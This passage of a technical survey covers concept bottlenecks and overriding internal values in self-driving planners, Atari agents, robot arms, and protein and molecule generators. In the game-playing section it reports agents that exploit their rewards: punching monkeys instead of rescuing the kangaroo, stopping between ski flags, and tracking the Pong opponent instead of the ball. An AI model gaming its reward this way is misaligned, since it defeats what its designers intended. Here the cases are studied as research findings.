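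The system of Chen and colleagues does not measure what is behind the car, so after overtaking it has no way to check whether it is safe to move back into the other lane. The researchers assumed that their car was always faster than the traffic and had the controller wait for a fixed time before moving back. This works in a game where the assumption holds, but would be dangerous on a road where another car might be catching up.

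One way to separate the two causes is to supply perfect measurements. In *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021), a learned controller received true values for similar quantities from the simulator. It completed the NoCrash drives almost perfectly and did better than versions that worked from images. This suggests that a short list of quantities can be enough for the simulator's tasks and that measuring them is the harder part. However, the controller also received points along its route, which made steering easier.

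### A concept layer on a real car

Newer planners often compare many possible paths instead of calculating the controls from a formula. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) added concepts to such a planner and ran it on a real car. The original planner scores 146 candidate paths by how closely they resemble human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. They replaced the final scoring layer with a concept classifier and a new scoring layer that receives only the concept values. Different versions used eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". On a simulated benchmark, the new planner drove about as well as the original.

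A screen in the car displayed the concept values, but nobody set them. On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar reading. This ruled out the cone but did not show whether the concept value caused the stop. Setting the value to zero at that spot would have tested this directly.

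In a second case, the car stopped near parked vehicles while the value for "close to another vehicle" was high. It drove on after the driver moved it further from them. The value came from an alternative version in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer, so overwriting it would not have affected the car.

The third case involved a missing variable. The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The researchers found that the planner received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had applied the brakes. Setting "close to cyclist" to 100 per cent would not have given the planner the cyclist's position.

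Kenny and colleagues tested whether the display helped people understand the car. After seeing the concept values in recordings of these events, 8 of 9 staff at the car's developer, Motional, and 27 of 30 members of the public understood more accurately why the car had behaved as it did. In a further study, 99 people watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human had driven while the planner ran in the background. In surprising situations, those who saw the concept values predicted the car's behaviour better than those who saw its speed and steering, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

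The researchers describe the explanations as causally faithful because the scoring layer receives only the concept values. But those values may also carry information that their names don't describe. On average, 23 per cent of the classifier's positive readings were correct. The labels also describe the whole scene, such as whether the car is at an intersection. If all 146 paths in a scene share the same labels, as the description of the training suggests, a perfect classifier would give them identical concept values and the planner could not choose between them.

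The planner's choice of path would then have to depend on leakage, which correcting the values would erase, as happened with the handwritten digits. If "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.9 for a path that brakes and 0.7 for one that continues, correcting both to 1 removes the difference that favoured braking. Displaying the values can therefore be useful even where setting them would make the planner worse.

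### Setting features in a trained planner

Two studies from 2026 looked for concepts inside planners trained without them. Both used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, only some of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will have a clear meaning. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, found groups of features that matched the intended route, speed and braking. Feeding the features to a small added network reduced errors in choosing a path by 3.44 per cent. They only read the features and did not set them to chosen values.

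In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) set the values of features in a planner that gives each candidate path separate scores, such as for collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. Several features were active when there was a car ahead. When the researchers replaced features like these with their average values, all the scores changed, including the one for traffic lights. A car stopped close ahead often means there is a traffic light nearby, and the planner had learned this association. Setting "car ahead" to zero could therefore also change how the planner judges traffic lights.

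To improve the driving, they held three features at zero in every scene. The table shows some of the results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Higher scores are better.

| Score | Before | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

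The planner became more cautious and made less progress. The edited planner also scored higher overall than the original planner without the autoencoder, which scored 0.524. But the choice of autoencoder mattered too, since autoencoders of the same type but different sizes gave overall scores from 0.418 to 0.552 with no features set to zero.

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features for their effect on the scores and did not name them. One appeared to harm several scores, and the other two tended to be active with it. The edit therefore shows that clamping a few internal variables can change driving, but not that a person can ask for a named change and get it. They tested the edit on only one benchmark, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to other roads or to a complete drive, where each action affects the next image.

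Named features have been easier to set in models that predict how other road users will move. *Words in Motion* (2024) changes these predictions by adding directions for recognisable features of motion to the model's activations, and reports that the method also works on data with unfamiliar characteristics. These edits change the forecast but do not control a car. For a robot arm, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to adjust the strength of activation steering as the arm moves, which gives an internal variable such as speed its own target value.

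## Game-playing agents and robots

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over a whole game or task.

Unlike the hand-written driving controllers, a reinforcement-learning agent learns f from reward. It may therefore use a concept in a way nobody intended, even when every concept value is correct. This happened with agents that play the video game Pong.

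### From objects to relations to actions

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for nine Atari games. Each policy works in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, size, colour, and current and previous positions.
2. Functions written by people compute relations from this list, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball.
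3. An action selector uses the relations to choose a move.

The researchers trained the action selector as a small neural network, then converted it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right if the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

In the main experiments, the object list came from the game's memory and was almost perfect, so any misuse of a concept was due to f. The researchers also trained neural-network versions on lists that missed 5 per cent of the objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. These agents learned about as well as they did with the almost perfect lists in every game but one.

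### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The agent's tree compared the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were correlated at 0.996. Following the opponent therefore worked about as well as following the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

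Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the concept agents and standard deep agents, which learn directly from the screen image. Maps of the image regions that mattered to the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the shortcut.

Setting the opponent's position to its true value could presumably restore the concept agent's performance in this test, because the agent relies on that position and the opponent still follows the ball. The same correction would not help in another version of the game, in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. There the agent could have the correct position of every object and still follow a paddle that no longer follows the ball.

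### Removing a concept and retraining

A person can restrict these agents by removing objects, properties, relations or actions, or by blocking a relation for a particular pair of objects. For Pong, the researchers removed the opponent from the object list and trained the agent on the remaining objects. This changes what f learns, so it is not an intervention. An intervention would instead fix the opponent's position at one value in the trained tree, which would probably just keep the agent's paddle near that height.

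The agent trained without the opponent's position could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. In other games, the researchers also used concepts to define extra rewards. The table shows average game scores. "Guided" agents had concepts removed, received extra rewards, or both.

| Game | Deep agent | Unguided concept agent | Guided concept agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
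| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |

In Kangaroo, the player should climb to the top floor to rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Unguided agents learned to punch monkeys. An extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo led the guided agents to complete the level.

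The first extra reward in Skiing depended on the skier's distance to the next pair of flags, and the agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed. In Boxing, the guided agent did worse than the unguided one. The researchers had removed the objects' previous positions, among other things, and these may have been more useful than they seemed.

### When each action changes the next input

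An image classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect its results on the others, but a single mistake in a game can end the attempt. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step will survive a 200-step game only about 13 per cent of the time. Less serious mistakes can lead the agent into situations that its training did not cover, where both g and f are less reliable and further mistakes are more likely.

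An override can have the same effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) mathematically describes the loop in which the robot's action changes its physical state and the next observation depends on the new state. In a made-up example, an override makes a robot arm rise 0.5 cm more than usual at every step. If nothing counteracts this, the arm is 30 cm too high after 60 steps.

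If the policy also lowers the arm by a tenth of any excess height at each step, the excess levels off at 5 cm, where the two effects cancel out. But the policy learned this correction from examples near the normal height, so if a stronger override lifts the arm far above that range, the policy may no longer lower it.

The situations an agent meets also change during ordinary training. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, point out that an untrained agent mostly stays near the start of a game, while a better one gets further and meets situations for which it has no concept labels. They therefore gathered labels in several rounds, each time using the latest policy. In balancing a pole on a moving cart, this method achieved 100 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 53 per cent when they gathered all labels in one round.

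Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong concept values over whole games. In one game, the agent must use a key to open a door. At each step, they gave each of the agent's 12 concepts a 20 per cent chance of being changed at random, which would leave all 12 unchanged at only about 7 per cent of steps. The reward dropped substantially, then recovered as they set more of the concepts to their true values throughout the game. Three other games showed the same pattern. In individual situations, changing only the concept for whether the door was open was enough to change the agent's next action.

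Persistent errors would probably do more harm than these random ones, as with the driving controllers. For example, an agent whose encoder always misread the door could get stuck in front of it.

### Correcting robots in a game of tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested corrections on physical robots. In their game, two defenders try to stop two attackers from reaching a goal. Either side can remove an opponent by tagging it from close range. The defenders' model has five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is in range, which opponent to pursue, the attackers' strategy, and each opponent's direction and distance.

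The researchers trained the defenders in simulation, then used the same policies on small wheeled robots without further training. A program supplied the true concept values at every step. A second model had only the first three kinds of concept and a side channel. The table shows how often the defenders won.

| Model | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
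| Five kinds of concept | 83% | 84% | 25% | 95% |
| Three kinds and a side channel | 51% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the first model's concept values became much less accurate. Its error rate in identifying which opponent to pursue rose from 20 per cent in simulation to 92 per cent. Correcting the values raised the win rate to 95 per cent, so f still worked well on the real robots when it received the right values.

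The second model lacked the concepts for direction and distance, and this, rather than its side channel, could explain most of the gap between the models. When the researchers corrected only the other three concepts in the first model, it won just 20 per cent of its games. The drop from 10 per cent to zero is also only two games, because each result on real robots comes from 20 games.

Correcting more concepts did not always help. The first model won 80 per cent of its games on real robots when the researchers corrected only direction and distance, but 60 per cent when they also corrected range and the opponent to pursue. If these figures also come from 20 games each, the difference is four games and could be chance. Zabounidis and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the model making more errors about the attackers' strategy. A correction in the tag game changes how the defenders move,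 and therefore what the encoder receives at the next step, which does not happen in an image classifier.

The researchers also tried overriding the concepts in simulation. Setting the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right" sent the defenders to that side, and setting "in range" to true made them try to tag far more often. The concepts had roughly the effects that their names suggest, but making both defenders pursue the same opponent lowered their win rate.

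Programs supplied the values in all these experiments. A person would have much less time to check and correct a concept while a robot is moving. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls for more studies of whether concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning help people in practice.

### Units linked to words in a robot's network

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots. The resulting model has no built-in concept layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for internal units that were still linked to words after this training and could change how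 a robot moves.

Part of each layer computes a weighted sum:

output = a₁·w₁ + a₂·w₂ + a₃·w₃ + …

Each unit's activation, a, depends on the input, while its w is a fixed list of numbers. The model's final step converts such lists into words or movement commands, and applying it to a single w gives the words that the unit makes more likely. The top words for one unit included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". The researchers grouped units with similar words and clamped their activations at a chosen number, which required no new training data.

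They first tested the model OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, such as putting objects into containers. On average, the robot's hand moved about 28 per cent further when they clamped "fast" units than when they clamped "slow" ones. The difference ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on how many units they clamped and at what value. Units linked to "up" had much more effect in later layers than in early ones.

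Häon and colleagues used another model, π0-FAST, to control a physical arm. They trained it further on recordings of the arm carrying a toy at various heights or speeds, with instructions that never mentioned either. They then set groups of six units to 10. The "low" group produced the lowest movements and the "slow" group the slowest, but the "high" and "fast" groups produced movements much like those without steering. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its usual movements as high and fast. Adding the words to the instruction had less effect than setting the units, and setting six random units changed little.

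At each step of the speed test, the researchers calculated the movement that every version of the model would make, but the arm carried out only the unsteered one. The result shows that the "slow" units shorten the next movement in situations the normal policy reaches, but the test did not measure how the arm would behave if it moved slowly throughout the task. In the height test, the arm did carry out the steered movements.

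The group names are also approximate. Three of the six "slow" units favoured "safe" rather than "slow", and one of the "low" units also favoured "high". The researchers warn that a group may combine different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

### Keeping a reading within limits

Clamping a unit applies the same value whether the robot is already moving slowly or not. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead adjust the activations only when necessary. They train a linear probe to read a property of the robot's behaviour, and the user chooses a range for the reading. If the reading is outside the range, the method makes the smallest change that brings it to the nearest limit:

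change = (nearest limit − reading) × W ÷ |W|²

W is the probe's direction and |W| is its length. With the earlier activations (2, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2. If the range is 3 to 4, the method adds (0.6, 0.8), which raises the reading to 3. If the reading were already 3.5, the method would change nothing, but a method that always adds (0.6, 0.8) would raise it to 4.5, above the range.

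The researchers tested this on π0.5, a related model, and compared it with giving the model better instructions and with the method of Häon and colleagues. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted. The wine bottle task was simulated, and the others used a physical arm.

| Wanted behaviour | No steering | Instruction | Clamped units | Reading kept in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
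| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The method guarantees that the probe's reading is in range, but not that the robot behaves as intended. In about a quarter of the attempts with the mug, the arm still held it by the rim. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained the probes on recordings of the unsteered robot from the same evaluation, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works with unfamiliar objects or rooms. They also counted a task as successful once the robot had picked up the chosen object, without requiring it to use the blender or oven.

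Changing the activations is not always the best approach. When the aim was to carry an object below 10 cm or above 20 cm, directly limiting the arm's movement commands worked well. Clamping units kept the object below 10 cm about 74 per cent of the time but never kept it above 20 cm. A programmer can easily write a rule for height. An internal variable is more useful for making the arm choose a handle over a rim, because a rule for that is much harder to write.

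### Moving the object

Policies of this kind can fail when an object is only a few centimetres from its usual place. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested how overriding a policy's activations affects this. They recorded the activations during one task, then copied them back into the model at every step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 attempts. Two other models did so in 52 and 57 per cent of attempts.

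The same method worked on a physical arm in 44 of 52 attempts. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the copied activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. Without them, it went to the object's new position.

Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that these policies tie movements to fixed positions in the workspace. But the override itself may explain much of the result, because it replaced the activations for the planned movements near the end of the network, leaving little opportunity for the current image to affect them. The test does show that when an override blocks feedback, the arm can complete a smooth movement towards an object that is no longer there.

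Smaller edits also had unpredictable effects. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in five models and removed them one at a time. Depending on the model, removing a feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, probably because several features carried the same information. But in most layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, at least 40 per cent of the removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

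Some of this difficulty may come from treating each feature as a single number, when something like an object's position needs several. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) groups the numbers in threes and uses these groups to redirect a robot's reach from one object to another. The researchers chose the groups on one set of scenes and tested them on others. Near the model's output, changing a single group reproduced 99.7 per cent of the effect of copying in the full activations, compared with 98.2 per cent for a single ordinary feature.

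In an earlier layer that represents the image, the groups did worse than ordinary features, reproducing 85 per cent of the effect compared with 97 per cent, although the edit needed about 20 groups compared with 36 features. This test measured only the first stretch of movement that the model planned, before the arm's motion could change the camera's view.

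## Proteins and molecules designed to chosen property values

A classifier or a robot receives an existing input, so a person can often look up the true values of the input's concepts. A *generative model* produces something new, such as an image, a protein or a small molecule. If a chemist sets "four-membered ring" to true before the model generates a molecule, there is no true value to compare the setting with, so every intervention in this case is an override. A researcher can still easily test the result by measuring the property in the finished design and comparing it with the request.

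### Named concepts and an unnamed channel

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) puts a concept layer inside several kinds of image generator. The layer represents each named concept with embeddings, as a concept embedding model does, and has an unnamed embedding for everything else, because no practical list of concepts covers every detail of a face. The rest of the generator produces the image from both parts, so the design includes a side channel.

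To test control, the researchers collected 1,000 generated pictures for each concept, all of which a separate classifier had judged to lack it. They then set the concept to "present", generated each picture again and reran the classifier. With eight concepts for faces, their best generator added the concept in 25.6 per cent of the pictures. The best comparable conditional model, which receives the target values as an extra input and has no bottleneck, did so in 9.2 per cent. With 40 concepts, the figures were 23.1 and 2.9 per cent. The concept layer helped, but about three-quarters of the requests still failed.

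Removing the unnamed embedding did not improve control. Success fell to 16.5 per cent, and the pictures became much worse.

### Keeping the two parts apart

The unnamed channel weakens control if it also carries the named concepts. Ismail and colleagues therefore train the generator on three penalties at once:

total = L_task + α·L_concept + β·L_orth

L_task is the generator's usual training penalty, L_concept penalises wrong concept values, and α and β set the weights. L_orth, the *orthogonality penalty*, is the average size of the cosine similarity between each concept's embedding w and the unnamed embedding u:

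|w·u| ÷ (|w| × |u|)

This is 0 when the two lists of numbers are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. Without the penalty, the success rate on the faces fell from 25.6 to 19.9 per cent.

However, two embeddings at right angles can still carry the same information. Suppose a concept's embedding is (c, 0) and the unnamed embedding is (0, c). Their cosine similarity is 0 for any nonzero c, yet the generator can read c from either. If a user changes c in the first embedding, the second still contains the old value.

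*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) compares other penalties in a model of gene activity in single cells. The model's named concepts are cell type and tissue, and its unnamed values should hold everything else, including anything specific to the donor. To predict the gene activity a cell from the rectum would have in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, the researchers change the tissue and keep the unnamed values.

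An earlier version of this model penalised the covariance between named and unnamed values. That penalty would detect the copy of c above, but it misses differences in spread. Suppose an unnamed value is −1 or 1 in rectal cells and −3 or 3 in ileal ones, each equally often. Its average is zero in both tissues, so its covariance with tissue is zero, even though its absolute value identifies the tissue.

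The researchers simulated both situations. In one dataset, moving to the ileum shifted gene activity by the same amount in every donor. In the other, it tripled each donor's own pattern in 150 genes. They then edited cells from 20 donors whom the model had not seen in training, and divided two distances:

score = distance from edited cells to the donor's real ileal cells ÷ distance from typical ileal cells to the donor's real ileal cells

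A score below 1 means the edit is closer to that donor than a typical ileal cell is. With the covariance penalty, the median score was 0.06 to 0.09 on the first dataset but 1.09 to 1.30 on the second. The researchers then added a *kernel* penalty, which checks whether cells with similar concept values also have similar unnamed values and so detects differences in spread. The score on the second dataset fell to 0.15. When they made the combined penalty ten times stronger, the score rose to 2.16 because the edits overshot and produced cells unlike any in the ileum.

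They also used real cells from people with inflammatory bowel disease. They withheld all 4,100 ileal cells of one stem-cell type, edited 6,342 rectal cells of that type, and compared the results with the withheld cells. With the covariance penalty alone, the edited cells had a distance score of 0.95 from the withheld cells, barely lower than the 0.96 of the closest existing group of cells. With both penalties, the score was 0.41.

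Part of the reason can be seen in the *edit ratio*, which is the change in the model's output when the concept flips, divided by the size of the original output. The ratio was 0.04 with a weak covariance penalty, so the model almost ignored the tissue setting, and 0.67 with both penalties. Each result comes from a single training run. The best penalty weight was 20 times higher for the real cells than for the simulated ones, so a developer could not copy it from one dataset to another.

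### A protein model with 718 concepts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a sequence of letters. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to fill in missing letters and given 718 concepts. The program Biopython calculates 14 of these from the sequence, including electric charge and molecular weight. The other 704 come from database annotations, such as the protein's species and function. The researchers built versions with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

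The model fills a gap in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the incomplete sequence into a summary of the whole and a list of activations for each position.
2. The concept layer predicts the 718 values from the summary, with numerical properties scaled from 0 to 1, and multiplies each value by a learned embedding.
3. A separate network computes an unnamed embedding for the gap.
4. A weighted sum of the named and unnamed parts gives each amino acid a score, which the model converts into a probability.

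Training uses the same three kinds of penalty as the image generators, but here the main task is filling gaps, and the model is penalised for errors in doing so. The researchers chose independent training to reduce leakage.

To make a protein less water-repellent, a user can have the model lower its *GRAVY* score, the average water-repellence of its amino acids. The model estimates how much each amino acid raises the predicted score and removes the 5 per cent that raise it most, up to 25 of them. It then sets the GRAVY concept to its minimum and fills the gaps. In a test on 50 proteins, choosing the positions this way changed the properties twice as much as choosing them at random.

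The effect of the GRAVY setting also depends on the unnamed part. Suppose only valine, which repels water, or serine, which does not, can fill a gap, and valine's score exceeds serine's by 4c + u. The GRAVY setting is c, and the unnamed part's contribution is u. If u is 0, lowering c from 0.5 to 0 reduces valine's probability from 88 to 50 per cent. If the surrounding sequence raises u to 3, the same change reduces it only from 99 to 95 per cent.

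Because the last step is a weighted sum, a developer can spot a useless setting from its weights before using it. When the researchers deliberately scaled the share of "aromatic" (ring-bearing) amino acids badly, that concept's weights in the final layer were almost zero, and setting it had no effect.

### How the researchers scored control

For each of the 14 calculated properties, Ismail and colleagues tried to raise the value in the 10,000 proteins where it was lowest and lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest. They counted an edit as successful if the property moved in the requested direction. The concept model succeeded almost every time, about 16 per cent better than two conditional models trained on the same data, and its average change was about three times as large as theirs.

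One conditional model does not predict concepts, so it could not choose which amino acids to remove, and it removed them at random. That alone could explain much of its smaller effect, but the other conditional model chose amino acids by the same method as the concept model and still did worse.

Moving in the right direction is a lenient standard, because proteins with extreme values would tend to move towards the average even if the model filled the gaps with ordinary amino acids. In the 50-protein test, setting the concept to its minimum or maximum moved the property by only about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale, partly because of the limit on replacements. Repeating the edit three times moved the property further. Larger models were better at filling gaps but no easier to control.

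The worked example was siltuximab, an approved antibody drug with a large water-repellent patch on its surface. Such patches can make antibodies clump together or dissolve poorly. The researchers asked for a lower GRAVY score with at most five changes to the sequence. GRAVY averages a value assigned to each amino acid, 4.2 for valine and −0.8 for serine, so replacing five valines with serines in a chain of 200 amino acids lowers the score by 5 × 5 ÷ 200 = 0.125.

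The concept model lowered the GRAVY score more than every other system compared except LaMBO-2, which was trained specifically to reduce it. Software then predicted the shapes of the new antibodies and calculated their surface properties. The concept model's designs were among those that changed these properties least, while replacing amino acids at random with water-attracting ones changed them much more. All of these results come from calculations, and the researchers did not report making any of the proteins in a laboratory.

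### When the labels and the scores share a formula

Biopython supplied both the training labels for the 14 properties and the scores for the finished designs. The tests therefore show that the model learned to work backwards from Biopython's formulas. This is enough for molecular weight, because the sequence determines the weight. For other properties, the formula is a rough substitute for what a designer wants. The instability index, for instance, adds up table values for neighbouring pairs of amino acids and does not measure whether a protein is stable.

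GRAVY has the same limitation because it depends on how many of each amino acid a protein contains, not on where they are. Replacing a valine buried inside siltuximab lowers the score as much as replacing one in the surface patch. Anyone wanting only a lower score could calculate the best replacements without a neural network. The model is useful to the extent that it also keeps the protein plausible, which the researchers also judged by calculation.

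Scoring designs with a separate neural network can introduce a different bias. In *PropMolFlow*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a conditional generator for small molecules and scored its output with a predictor of the same architecture. They then used quantum mechanics to recalculate the properties of up to 1,000 molecules per property. The predictor consistently underestimated how far the molecules were from their targets. For the gap between two electron energy levels, the molecules missed their targets by an average of 0.391 electronvolts according to the predictor, but the predictor's values differed from the quantum calculations by an average of 0.204 electronvolts.

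Predictors can also be unreliable for unusual requests. *PolymerGPT* (2026) reports that its generator and property predictor were trained on different ranges of values, and mostly tests targets within both ranges.

### Replacing a value or searching for one

*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) compared two ways of setting concepts in a generator of small molecules. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a molecule with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms. Each concept records whether the molecule contains a particular structure, such as a four-membered ring. A program can check this exactly in the finished molecule, so using the same rule to assign labels and to score results does little harm here.

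The first method builds a concept layer into the generator and replaces the value directly. The second, from *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, leaves an existing generator unchanged. Like Laguna and colleagues' method for X-ray classifiers, it uses a probe to search for a small edit that reaches the target. Here the edit can change each number in the latent vector by at most 0.5.

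The table shows how often each method added the requested structure. An invalid molecule counted as a failure. In the "balanced" sets, each structure was neither very common nor very rare in the training data, and the "less correlated" sets also avoided structures that tend to occur together.

| Concepts | Conditional model | Value replaced directly | Search | Value replaced, others adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
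| 10, balanced | 16.1% | 32.0% | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| 10, less correlated | 25.1% | 32.5% | 20.0% | 33.8% |
| 35, balanced | 15.4% | 17.8% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| 35, less correlated | 15.1% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 25.1% |

Direct replacement did best with ten concepts, but its advantage mostly disappeared with 35. It also had more off-target effects, leaving 55 per cent of the other concepts unchanged in the test with ten balanced concepts, compared with 67 per cent for the search and 78 per cent for the conditional model. With its limit reduced from 0.5 to 0.2, the search left 78 per cent unchanged, but its success rate fell from 18.8 to 13.3 per cent.

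The last column gives results for targets adjusted to avoid impossible combinations of concepts. The set of 35 balanced concepts includes both "contains nitrogen" and "contains a carbon–nitrogen bond", so a user who turns on the bond while nitrogen stays off is asking for a molecule that cannot exist. Balaji and colleagues therefore also tried changing the other concepts as little as necessary to match some molecule in the training data. Success with this set rose from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent, so unrealistic combinations had caused many of the failures. However, the user no longer changes only one concept. The search did worse with these targets, adding the structure in less than 10 per cent of attempts.

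Before any intervention, the concept layer had little effect on the quality of the molecules. The original generator's molecules were valid 73.8 per cent of the time, and 86.5 per cent of the valid ones were distinct. With the concept layer, 68.5 to 74.1 per cent were valid across the four concept sets, and 83.0 to 91.6 per cent of those were distinct. The mix of molecules was closer to the real data with the layer than without it.

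However, the concept values matched the structures in the finished molecules only 62 to 71 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time for a perfectly balanced concept. The researchers suspect that other information leaked through the simple concept layer, and they plan to try concept embeddings instead.

### Targets outside the training range

*Known Unknowns* (2025) notes that materials with properties beyond the known range are of particular interest, but generators typically struggle to produce them. The most detailed figures come from conditional models without a bottleneck. In *One Sequence, Many Decodings*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked such a model for 200 molecules at each of several molecular weights. They counted a molecule as a hit if its weight was within half a standard deviation (about 66 daltons) of the target.

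| Requested weight (daltons) | Average weight obtained | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 220 | 69% |
| 290 | 276 | 88% |
| 360 | 353 | 96% |
| 450 | 444 | 94% |
| 600 | 413 | 24% |

Asking the model for molecules of 600 daltons produced lighter molecules on average than asking for 450. Few training molecules weighed more than about 450 daltons, and the model reached its maximum sequence length before it could add enough atoms. A user could not have predicted this from the request alone.

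The model did better at the extremes of some other properties, but the tolerance made certain targets easy to hit. For a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1, the researchers set a target of 0.95 and accepted anything above about 0.87. Roughly a tenth of ordinary molecules score 0.86 or more. The researchers also used the same software to calculate the labels and the results.

To test rare values, Zeng and colleagues set each target at the 99th percentile of the training data and checked the resulting molecules with independent quantum calculations. The calculated values centred on the target for polarizability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud. For the energy gap, they centred on 8.95 electronvolts, below the target of 9.36.

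Other generators show the same pattern. *Molexar* (2026) links success to how common the requested value was in training, and *Latent Flow Matching for Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) reports larger misses as targets move outside the training range. A concept layer would probably not solve this problem, because the generator would still have few or no examples of such molecules.

Ismail and colleagues tried one extreme setting in their protein model. They set a species concept, such as "rice" or "human", to ten times its highest normal value and gave the model proteins from other species. A classifier assigned most of the resulting proteins to the requested species. But the classifier chose among only four groups of organisms, so this result does not show that the proteins would fold or work.

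### Rare combinations and linked properties

Two ordinary targets can be hard to meet together. When Li and colleagues asked for a weight of 200 daltons and a drug-likeness score of 0.85, 44 per cent of the molecules met both targets. When they set only one target, 69 per cent met a weight of 180 and 94 per cent met a score of 0.86. If the two were independent, about 65 per cent should have met both. The drug-likeness formula includes weight and gives higher scores to medium-sized molecules, which probably explains the shortfall.

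In an easier test of the protein model, Ismail and colleagues changed GRAVY and electric charge in turn, and both moved in the requested direction 94 per cent of the time. Requests to raise both properties or to lower both rarely conflict. For example, replacing the amino acid aspartate, which attracts water and carries a negative charge, with valine raises both.

Setting one property in the protein model also changed others, much as the properties vary together in natural proteins. Some of these links follow from the formulas used to calculate the properties. All three aromatic amino acids also count towards Biopython's "helix fraction", so adding one raises both aromaticity and helix fraction unless it replaces another amino acid on the helix list. No control method could remove this overlap. Other links come from the training data, and a designer might reasonably want to vary those properties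 independently.

The researchers tested new combinations by training a similar model on pictures of coloured digits, with the amounts of red, green and blue as three of its concepts. The training digits came in seven colours, including cyan and magenta but not blue. When the researchers set the concepts to blue, the model drew blue digits, and it also succeeded with two other unseen colours. But blue only recombines settings the model had already seen, since both cyan and magenta contain full blue. Colour can also change without affecting a digit's shape, whereas changing one amino acid can alter how the whole protein folds. The researchers left tests of new combinations in proteins to future work.

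## Language models built with a concept layer

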